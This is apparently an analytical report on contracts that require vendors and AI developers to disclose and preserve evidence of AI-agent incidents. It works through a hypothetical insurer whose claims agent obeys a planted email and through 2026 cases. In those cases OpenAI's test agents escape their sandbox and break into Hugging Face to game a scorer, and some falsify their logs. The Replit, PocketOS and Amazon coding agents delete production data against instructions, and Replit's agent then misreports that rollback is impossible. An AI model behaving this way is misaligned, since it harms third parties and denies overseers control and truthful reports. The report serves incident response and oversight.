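The US Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause predates AI agents but is closer to what the insurer needs. Contractors that hold certain defence information must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department access for forensic analysis on request. An incident includes any action through a computer network that has a "potentially adverse" effect on a system or its information, so the department doesn't have to prove a leak first. Contractors must also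 include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that handle the same information. This addresses the weakness in the insurer's position, because a vendor bound by the requirement could not buy a model from a developer that refused to preserve evidence.

American civilian agencies have obtained less from OpenAI. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, approved a federal version of the services agreement on 30 April 2026. It removes arbitration and the customer's duty to cover third-party claims. It keeps the ordinary 12-month liability cap, except for fraud and for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Its clauses on security, liability and disputes do not add a duty to report an agent's misbehaviour or hand over logs. An agency could still add such a duty in its order form, which takes precedence over the rest of the agreement.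 A private customer should also use the order form, because OpenAI treats terms on a customer's purchase order as void.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for government buyers. They cover a seller's own use of AI in providing a service and AI systems that a seller builds to order, and they let an agency require its approval first. Such a requirement helps a buyer learn that a supplier is using AI at all, which is a simpler problem than investigating an incident. If the insurer outsources its claims handling and the contractor starts using an agent without telling it, the insurer may not know there is an agent to ask about.

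Banks and insurers in the EU can demand the assistance and audit terms that DORA requires, and large cloud providers offer separate addenda for this purpose. These terms are an insurer's strongest starting point, but DORA's general wording does not require suppliers to keep the exact text that the model received. An insurer that relies on that wording may therefore get prompt help from its supplier but very little evidence.

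### A clause for agent incidents

A clause written for agents would have to apply even when no data leaks, nobody breaks in, and the agent's credentials are valid. The table lists the elements of such a clause and applies them to the insurer's overnight incident. As in the earlier timeline, a manager notices the false payments at 8 a.m. on Tuesday and the insurer calls the vendor an hour later. The deadlines are illustrative, chosen to fit the insurer's own reporting duties.

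| Element | What the clause requires | The insurer's night |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vendor knows or reasonably suspects that the agent exceeded its instructions, obeyed an outsider or repeatedly broke the customer's rules | The false payments count even if no file leaves |
| Warning | The vendor warns every exposed customer within four hours | If the email fooled another insurer's agent on Monday morning, this insurer hears on Monday afternoon and switches its agent off |
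| Freezing records | Within four hours of the insurer's call, the vendor stops deletion and asks the developer in writing to do the same | By 1 p.m. on Tuesday |
| Delivering records | Within 48 hours of the call, the vendor supplies model inputs and outputs, tool calls, filter results and the identifiers that link each email to a payment | By 9 a.m. on Thursday, 26 hours before the GDPR notification is due |
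| Model version | The contract names the version; the vendor announces changes and logs which version handled each request | The insurer can see whether an update preceded the attack |
| Cooperation | Engineers answer questions and rerun the attack; the vendor gives a likely cause within 10 days and its final findings within 25 | The findings arrive about nine days before the final DORA report |
| Use of findings | The insurer may share them with regulators, police, policyholders, auditors and its own insurers, and rely on them in a dispute | The insurer can support its reports and its claim for the loss |
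| Suppliers further up | The vendor obtains matching promises from the developer or lists the ones it could not get | The insurer knows before signing that the developer may hold no copy |

The trigger is the hardest part to draft. If it covers every mistake, the vendor will send a notice each time the agent misreads a date, and the insurer will stop reading them. A minimum loss would reduce the number of notices, but a minimum of 1,000 dollars per payment would miss all 600 false claims, because each was below 500 dollars. The clause should therefore add up related losses over a period such as a day. It also needs a rule for errors with no obvious dollar value, such as requiring notice after a set number of decisions that contradict the policy terms.

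"Obeyed an outsider" also needs a careful definition. A claims agent is supposed to respond to what policyholders write, and a policyholder's request to change a bank account is a kind of instruction. The clause could refer to instructions from someone the deploying company has not authorised to direct the agent. That would cover the attacker's email but not ordinary correspondence.

A vendor can log which model version it called, but it cannot promise to preserve that version because the developer decides how long it remains available. The vendor could promise to rerun the attack within the first ten days, while the version is more likely to still exist, and to notify the insurer as soon as the developer announces that it will retire the model.

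The clause should also state that a warning is not an admission of fault, as Anthropic's breach notices already do. Otherwise, the vendor's lawyers would want to review every warning, and four hours would not be enough. The clause also needs a consequence for deleting records the vendor had to freeze. An arbitrator will struggle to value the loss from a missing log, so the parties could agree in advance that in that case the vendor must prove its filter worked.

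### Who can obtain such a clause

Suppliers accept stricter terms when a more powerful customer, such as OpenAI, asks for them. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires its suppliers to notify it within 48 hours of an "actual or suspected" security incident, and its *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to keep evidence of approved data transfers and produce it on request. OpenAI promises its own customers notice only after it becomes aware of a breach, with no limit in hours. The supplier rules also concern security rather than misbehaving agents, and a supplier can monitor a few large customers more easily than a developer can monitor a very large number, but OpenAI evidently considers suspicion a workable trigger for notice.

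The insurer probably has more influence over the vendor than the vendor has over the developer. A small vendor may sign almost anything to win a large insurer, and may promise records it cannot get. A large insurer that contracts directly with a developer, as Travelers did for its claims assistant, can negotiate with the company that holds the information. Regulated companies can also tell a supplier that they cannot lawfully buy without certain terms, and a supplier that refuses loses a whole industry's business. A retailer with a refund agent lacks that argument and has to rely on the size of its order.

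A developer often cannot tell a hijacked claims agent from one doing its job. That is a good reason not to promise to detect such incidents, but a much weaker reason to withhold records from a customer who has reported one. Secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold them, since redaction can usually protect other customers' data and details that would help attackers.

The cost of investigations is a more serious objection. If one planted email works against thousands of agents, a developer could receive thousands of requests for individual investigations in the same week. It could reasonably give all customers their own records automatically, along with a single shared analysis of the cause, and charge for anything more. A developer that has promised to store nothing cannot also promise to preserve evidence, so in that case the clause should require the vendor to keep the complete record,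 with a copy for the insurer.

Liability is probably the strongest reason, though suppliers are less likely to state it. A complete log may prove that the filter failed. In return for the records, the insurer can, for example, accept the ordinary liability cap if the vendor delivers them on time and remove the cap if it does not. A vendor that trusts its product should be willing to accept these terms.

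Readers cannot tell from published terms how often large customers have already made such bargains, or how companies behave in practice. A developer may call an affected vendor within the hour although its terms allow far longer, and a vendor may ignore a strict clause until its customer threatens to leave. Before signing, the insurer can test a vendor's promise by asking for the full record of one ordinary claim from the previous week. If the vendor takes a month to find it, a 48-hour deadline in the contract will not speed up the search after an attack.

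## Incidents caused by developers' own agents: who was told and when

Several incidents in 2026 show how developers handled disclosure in practice. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves got into other organisations' systems or sent them false information. Each company was its own deployer, so it could warn the affected organisations directly, without going through a vendor. The Australian government still waited more than two months for a warning.

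### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an isolated environment and without some of the safeguards in its public products. Some agents escaped onto the internet, where they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's own systems.

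Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous AI agents and lists the repairs, but the company did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. For three days OpenAI was in much the same position as the insurer, asking a supplier about an incident. It did not know that its own agents had caused it.

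According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, but staff did not yet link it to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference.

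OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It gave the warning within a day of making the connection, but nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. The warning also depended on both companies' records. The insurer could give its vendor the accounts, addresses and times from that night in the first call, since the vendor may have a matching entry that it has not recognised as part of an attack.

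### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks before 19 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to both the May findings and the June alert.

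On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and tightened the rules. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI did quickly warn one outside company, JFrog, which makes the software that the agents had exploited. It reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. OpenAI had its own reason to do this, since JFrog could repair the flaw.

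Hugging Face might have wanted an early warning too. In May, agents in other training runs used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials, and some created a repository on its platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack, and it may have recognised what happened only in hindsight. But a warning in May or June would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for exposed credentials and cancel them.

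OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Other employees had seen it in May. If a contract starts a deadline when the supplier "becomes aware" of an incident, the parties may dispute when that happened, because weeks can pass between an engineer noticing something odd and a manager understanding it. The insurer could ask for wording that counts the knowledge of any employee who monitors the system.

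### How long others waited

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. Most of the dates below come from their report, OpenAI's own report and the accounts of those affected. "No firm date" means that the published accounts used for the table do not establish one.

| Case | Agents acted | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Time from action to notice | Who supplied the facts | What stayed undisclosed |
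|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with earlier warning signs | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 9 days | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Full transcripts and most of the agents' raw reasoning |
| Customer's application on Modal | From 9 July | By 28 July | No firm date | 27 July from Hugging Face, 28 July from Modal | Unknown | Hugging Face, Modal, OpenAI | The customer's name |
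| Account at "Organization 1" | 9–13 July | 20 July | No firm date | 28 July, without a name | Unknown | OpenAI | The organisation's name |
| German wiki | By June | Unconfirmed | No firm date | 4 September | Unknown | Outside researchers | When OpenAI's staff found out |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | No firm date | 10 September | By 2 October | At least 10 weeks | Mostly OpenAI | When OpenAI found out |
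| OpenAI's other notices | Various dates | During its review | More than 100 organisations by 26 September | About 1 October | Varies | OpenAI | Most of the names |
| Anthropic's visa forms and police tip | No firm date | Accounts conflict | Accounts conflict | October | Disputed | Mostly Anthropic | How long Anthropic waited |

Modal is a cloud company that runs other companies' software. One of its customers had put an application on the internet that let anyone run code without logging in. An OpenAI agent took control of the application, and agents then used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal says that its platform was not compromised and that no other customer's work was affected. It attributes the weakness to the customer's settings. As the supplier, Modal has an interest in that explanation, but OpenAI also reported that the application had no login.

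Other companies told the public about the Modal incident before OpenAI named it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Hugging Face mentioned the hijacked environment in a technical write-up on 27 July, and Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the next day that it belonged to a Modal customer. In an update that same day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident and said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. When Fortune (2026) asked about Modal, OpenAI referred it to that update.

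The Modal customer's situation is closer to the insurer's than Hugging Face's is, because the customer depended on a supplier's platform. OpenAI said in July that it planned to notify "service owners". If that meant Modal and not the customer, the customer had to rely on Modal to pass the warning on. An insurer in that position could ask its hosting company to forward any such notice within hours.

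OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework in the coming weeks for reporting such behaviour.

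The wiki's moderators had started deleting the agents' pages in June, but they could not tell from the posts who was responsible. Researchers later noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI addresses came to the wiki. According to Fortune, the researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The timing fits that conclusion, but the visits do not prove what the employees understood or decided.

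In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the authorities heard nothing about it until September. The confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and the agents' visits to several other Australian government sites involved public information. The ten-week delay may have done little damage here, but the authorities could not assess the damage until they knew about the incident. After a delay that long, a company that deletes its server logs after 30 days would no longer have the logs from the incident.

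### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

In late July OpenAI described a handful of affected accounts. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity". The cases include agents that bypassed access restrictions, used exposed credentials, inserted commands into websites or turned public pages into message boards.

OpenAI also contacts organisations when it cannot tell whether information was meant to be public, so a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private data. This is better than waiting for proof, because the organisation usually knows whether it meant to publish a file and OpenAI usually does not. But the organisation still has to investigate, and it can do that only if its own logs go back far enough.

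OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records and expects the review to take months, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. TechSpot reports that the work occupies roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors and costs more than 500,000 dollars a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. The insurer's losses on the false claims would pay for less than 15 hours of this search. No customer could expect a search on this scale for one incident, but the insurer would not need one, because it could tell the developer which account and which night to check.

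The number of notices does not measure how serious the incidents were. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems. Some of these cases involved employees' personal data, and most had not been public before. The complaint's "dozens" and OpenAI's "more than 100" may both be right, since OpenAI's total includes organisations where it could not establish that anything improper had happened.

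The state bases its case on unfair competition law and an alleged continuing threat to public safety. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every large developer faces such risks. The public has nonetheless learned more about the number of incidents from the lawsuit than from OpenAI's individual notices, because those went only to the organisations concerned.

OpenAI's published total counts organisations, so it doesn't show whether individuals received a warning. Those individuals include ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents sent to outside websites, who are among the few affected people who had an agreement with OpenAI. If the images were personal data, data protection law may also have given some of these users a right to be told, depending on where they lived and how great the risk was.

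In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department and that one had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Accounts conflict over how long the company waited before informing those affected. Both recipients already had the false information in their files, but without notice they could hardly have discovered that it came from an AI agent, because a false form or tip from an agent can look just like one from a person. The federal government responded by demanding that companies inform the entities involved.

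### What the victims could reconstruct

Hugging Face produced a detailed record of the agents' actions without access to OpenAI's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these from logs the agents had left in an outside environment they used for running code, then matched them with entries in its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, but investigators deciphered most of them.

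Fortune reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it ran the command only as a simulation. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The logs support that reading, but he could not learn from them what task the agents had received or why they had chosen Hugging Face.

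Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its logs. They were full of attack commands, so the safety filters of the leading commercial AI models it tried first blocked the work. It switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face avoided sending stolen credentials to other companies. An insurer that plans to use AI to read its own logs should test this use before an incident, because the logs may contain the same planted instructions that fooled its claims agent.

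The researchers who investigated the wiki had much less to work with, but they rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history. Both reconstructions were possible because the agents had left traces on systems that outsiders could read. The Medicare portal's operator presumably had a record of the requests too, but a record is of little use if nobody knows it contains an incident.

### What METR and Redwood could see

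The independent investigation had what the victims lacked, which was the agents' own reasoning. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main sources:

- About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning, most of them extremely long.
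- A copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

These sources showed that many agents were behind what had looked to Hugging Face like one campaign. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found the board, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

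METR and Redwood also revised the explanation of the motive. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because many had already worked out the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had reached them in the intended way. OpenAI's August account mentions the same mistake but still describes looking up solutions as a primary motive. Hugging Face could not have discovered from its logs that the attack was pointless, since only OpenAI knew that its scorer made no such check.

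If Hugging Face had been a customer deciding whether to switch an agent back on, the reason for the attacks would have mattered a great deal. If the agents attacked to get the answers, moving the answers elsewhere might help. If they kept attacking because they had an impossible task and misunderstood the rules, the same behaviour could appear in a very different setting.

Even METR and Redwood could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this was, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, which included some of the same transcripts. METR estimates that the final material covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. An insurer that receives a vendor's selection of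 relevant logs should ask how the vendor chose them.

The records had other weaknesses:

- In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had managed to make the log show something other than what they had actually done. All the examples that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
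- Because of the volume, AI agents did much of the reading, and METR describes them as often unreliable.

The investigators could not rerun the incident on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out some of the most useful tests.

OpenAI's safety filters initially obstructed METR and Redwood too. OpenAI then gave them a version of its model without the cybersecurity filters, along with enough computing capacity to process the data. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of free access. Hugging Face had no such help in the first days, though OpenAI later accepted it into a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller use of its models.

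### What critics said OpenAI left out

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that the industry could study them, and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. Fortune reported that other AI executives were also asking for details. OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August, 37 days after notifying Hugging Face.

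The report gave much of what they had asked for, but OpenAI had decided which questions outsiders could investigate. Fortune pointed out that METR and Redwood examined roughly the week of the breach and not the separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not assess whether the safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators paraphrased other passages, and state that OpenAI made no unexplained redactions that were important to their conclusions.

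METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Its account is still the best outside evidence about the agents' reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which was outside the agreed scope.

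According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR recommended before the investigation that independent investigators also find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's own published analysis, which nobody outside the company has confirmed, found that some of the relevant behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

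OpenAI wrote that there was "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Satter, 2026) reports that the company did not respond when Reuters asked whether this meant there had been some attempts. The answer matters to a deploying company because it often relies on human review as its own safeguard. The insurer's night staff, for example, would need to know if agents on the same model family had tried to mislead people.

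In November OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may get access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. With that access, they could find a problem before it reaches another company's systems. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material for security or intellectual property reasons. The published descriptions mention public reports but no duty to warn a customer.

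### How a customer's case may differ

Hugging Face, the wiki's moderators and the Australian government had not bought the agents that affected them, so they had no contract to rely on and OpenAI had no list of affected parties to start from. A developer can find a customer more easily, and may want to keep the customer's business. But the insurer's developer may know only the vendor, not the insurer. It could also treat the incident as the insurer's responsibility, which OpenAI could hardly do with agents it was running in its own tests.

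The developer may also have far fewer records when a customer runs the agent. OpenAI could review months of activity because it had kept 50 petabytes of records. If a customer waited 10 weeks for a warning, as Australia did, the developer would usually have deleted its copies, which it keeps for 30 days.

Publicity probably affected the speed as well. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI discovered its own role, and executives and journalists soon demanded explanations. A hijacked claims agent at one insurer would attract less attention, so these cases do not show how quickly a developer would answer a private request from the insurer's vendor.

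The cases also include only incidents that somebody found. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruders, and the wiki kept a public edit history. An organisation with neither would depend on the developer to find the incident in its own records. OpenAI uses AI systems to decide which records people read, so any incident those systems miss will not appear in its total, and the affected organisation will not be notified.

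## Incidents in customers' own deployments and who could reconstruct them

Unlike Hugging Face and the Australian government, a company whose own agent causes harm has a supplier it can question, and it is often the first to see the damage. The best-documented cases are a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant and three incidents in which coding agents deleted data or interrupted a service. The companies involved established most of what happened, but nobody has publicly settled why the agents acted as they did.

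### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by retrieving a company's emails and documents and passing them to a language model. A malicious email could make it leak whatever data it had retrieved, without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and called it EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and they published their findings on 11 June.

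Customers therefore used a vulnerable assistant for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. An early public warning would have helped attackers too, but customers who knew of the flaw might have kept Copilot away from outside email.

The eventual notice gave customers little usable information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity centre's record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and describes it in one sentence as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. Customers could hardly check whether anyone had exploited it, even with their own mailboxes to search, because the record did not describe what a malicious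 email would look like.

Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak to test how far an outsider could get with public information. They could tell that Copilot's software had neither filtered the malicious email nor stopped confidential data from leaving, but three questions remained:

- How was the filtering software designed, and what were its limits?
- Which wording in an email would trigger the failure?
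- Did the model mistake the hidden text for a user's request, or did it recognise the text as malicious and comply anyway?

An investigator would need Copilot's activity logs and reasoning traces to answer these questions. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the change logs for Microsoft's defences, because without them nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the repair is adequate. The adequacy of the repair matters most to a customer, who has to decide whether to keep using the product.

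Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw, and it has no known victims. The overnight attack on the insurer illustrates what might have happened if a criminal had found the flaw first.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

On Replit's platform, people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app there when the agent deleted his live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

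The agent then made the incident worse by telling Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he could not roll back the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reports. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback function that covers "any database changes", so he could have learned from the supplier's documentation that the agent might be wrong.

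Lemkin could tell what had been deleted without asking Replit, because he could see that the data was missing and had the whole conversation with the agent, screenshots of which he published. He had no independent record of the agent's work, since the agent and the database both ran on Replit's platform. SaaStr later listed what such platforms still need, including a complete audit trail, so that a company can see "exactly what the AI did and why".

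Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to SFist (2025), offered a refund. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would give each app separate databases for development and live use, improve its rollback system, give the agent access to Replit's own documentation, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

These changes show part of the cause. Lemkin had assumed that the test version of his app used its own database, but it shared one with the live version, so the agent could reach live data during development work. The missing documentation may also explain the false statement about rollback. SaaStr describes that statement as an attempt at concealment, but an agent that knew nothing about the rollback function could have written the same thing.

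The public explanation of why the agent ran the deletion during a freeze comes from the agent itself, which wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable in general, and this agent had just been wrong about something Lemkin could check. He similarly told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database.

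The insurer could face the same problem on its first morning. If the claims agent reported that the 600 payments were final, staff should still call the bank, which may be able to stop some of them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

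PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, tells this story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He published the exact command, why PocketOS had created the credential, and the agent's written explanation. PocketOS could supply all of this itself because the agent had worked with the company's files and Crane could question the agent.

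Crane did need Railway to find out whether the data still existed. He alerted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes and got a reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still had no answer about recovery. Railway's documentation stated that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

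Railway still had PocketOS's data. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Railway restored the database within a week and changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours. It announced this on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

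If the vendor's interface shows no records from the night of the incident, or support staff say the records are gone, the vendor may still have them in a backup that customers cannot see. The insurer should ask specifically about backups when it requests logs.

The two accounts agree on the command and how much access the credential gave, but assign blame differently. Crane writes that Railway's credentials could not be limited to particular operations or environments and that Railway gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a credential to one project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Both could be largely right, since a credential limited to one project could still have done more than manage web addresses, which was all PocketOS wanted it for.

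#### What the agent's "confession" can prove

When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it had broken the rules it was given. Crane treats this reply as the agent being "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* was more careful and advised readers to treat details the chatbot reported about itself skeptically.

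Some of the confession can be checked. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirms that it matches the wording of Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. Crane also knows independently that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But no outside record shows what the agent took the volume to be, so its claim that it guessed is harder to check. The text it read before the deletion would be better evidence. The explanation would look much weaker if an earlier response from Railway had labelled the volume as production data, and quite plausible if nothing had. Crane published the final command and the confession, but not the steps in between.

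Abdelwahab also writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" towards fixing something else. Railway could see the request arrive but not the model's reasoning, so this is an interpretation too. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to investigate the reasoning, but neither Crane's nor Railway's account includes an analysis from either company.

A supplier can find the cause more easily when the failure is in ordinary software. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the software that should have kept the agent in planning mode. The bug explains how the agent was able to act, and Cursor could fix it without knowing why the model ignored the instruction.

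#### The customer who was told the data was gone

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same mistake, with no AI agent involved as far as the customer's post shows. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same command on 13 April and asked whether Railway had any backup from its own infrastructure. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups.

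Publicity may account for the difference. Crane's post spread widely and Railway's chief executive had replied to it, whereas the earlier customer had written to a support forum. Or support staff may not have known that the backups could be used this way until engineers tried it for PocketOS. The earlier conversation may also have continued in a duplicate thread that the employee mentioned. In any case, a customer should not treat a support desk's first answer as the result of an investigation.

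Railway had already learned from the earlier request that one command could irreversibly destroy a customer's production data, and its documentation described the deletion as permanent. Railway added the 48-hour undo only after the agent incident.

### Amazon's dispute over its coding agent

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon built and used Kiro and ran the affected service, so it had every record that the other customers lacked. Outsiders still have two incompatible descriptions of the cause.

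The Decoder summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon responded that the event was extremely limited and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's statement at length, including its claim that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI.

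The two accounts may explain different things. Badly configured access explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, while the employees describe why it did so. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, Amazon names a contextual factor and the employees describe something closer to a cognitive error, and an incident can have both. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the access explanation, and the employees are anonymous, so readers cannot judge what they saw.

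Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems. That would reduce the risk whether the access settings or the agent's judgement was at fault, so the change doesn't establish which was.

Accounts of a second incident also differ. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but its statement neither rules out nor confirms an incident elsewhere in the company.

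Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. That report could settle many of the open questions. Amazon says it reviews operational failures this way even when no customer is affected, which is good practice for preventing the next one. But an unpublished report does not help a company decide whether to give Kiro access to its own systems.

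### Agents on the customer's side and agents on a hosted service

The table compares what each company could find out. For Amazon, the last three columns describe what outsiders could learn, because Amazon was its own supplier.

| Case | Where the agent ran | Records the customer had | What it needed from others | What it got, and when | Was the cause settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
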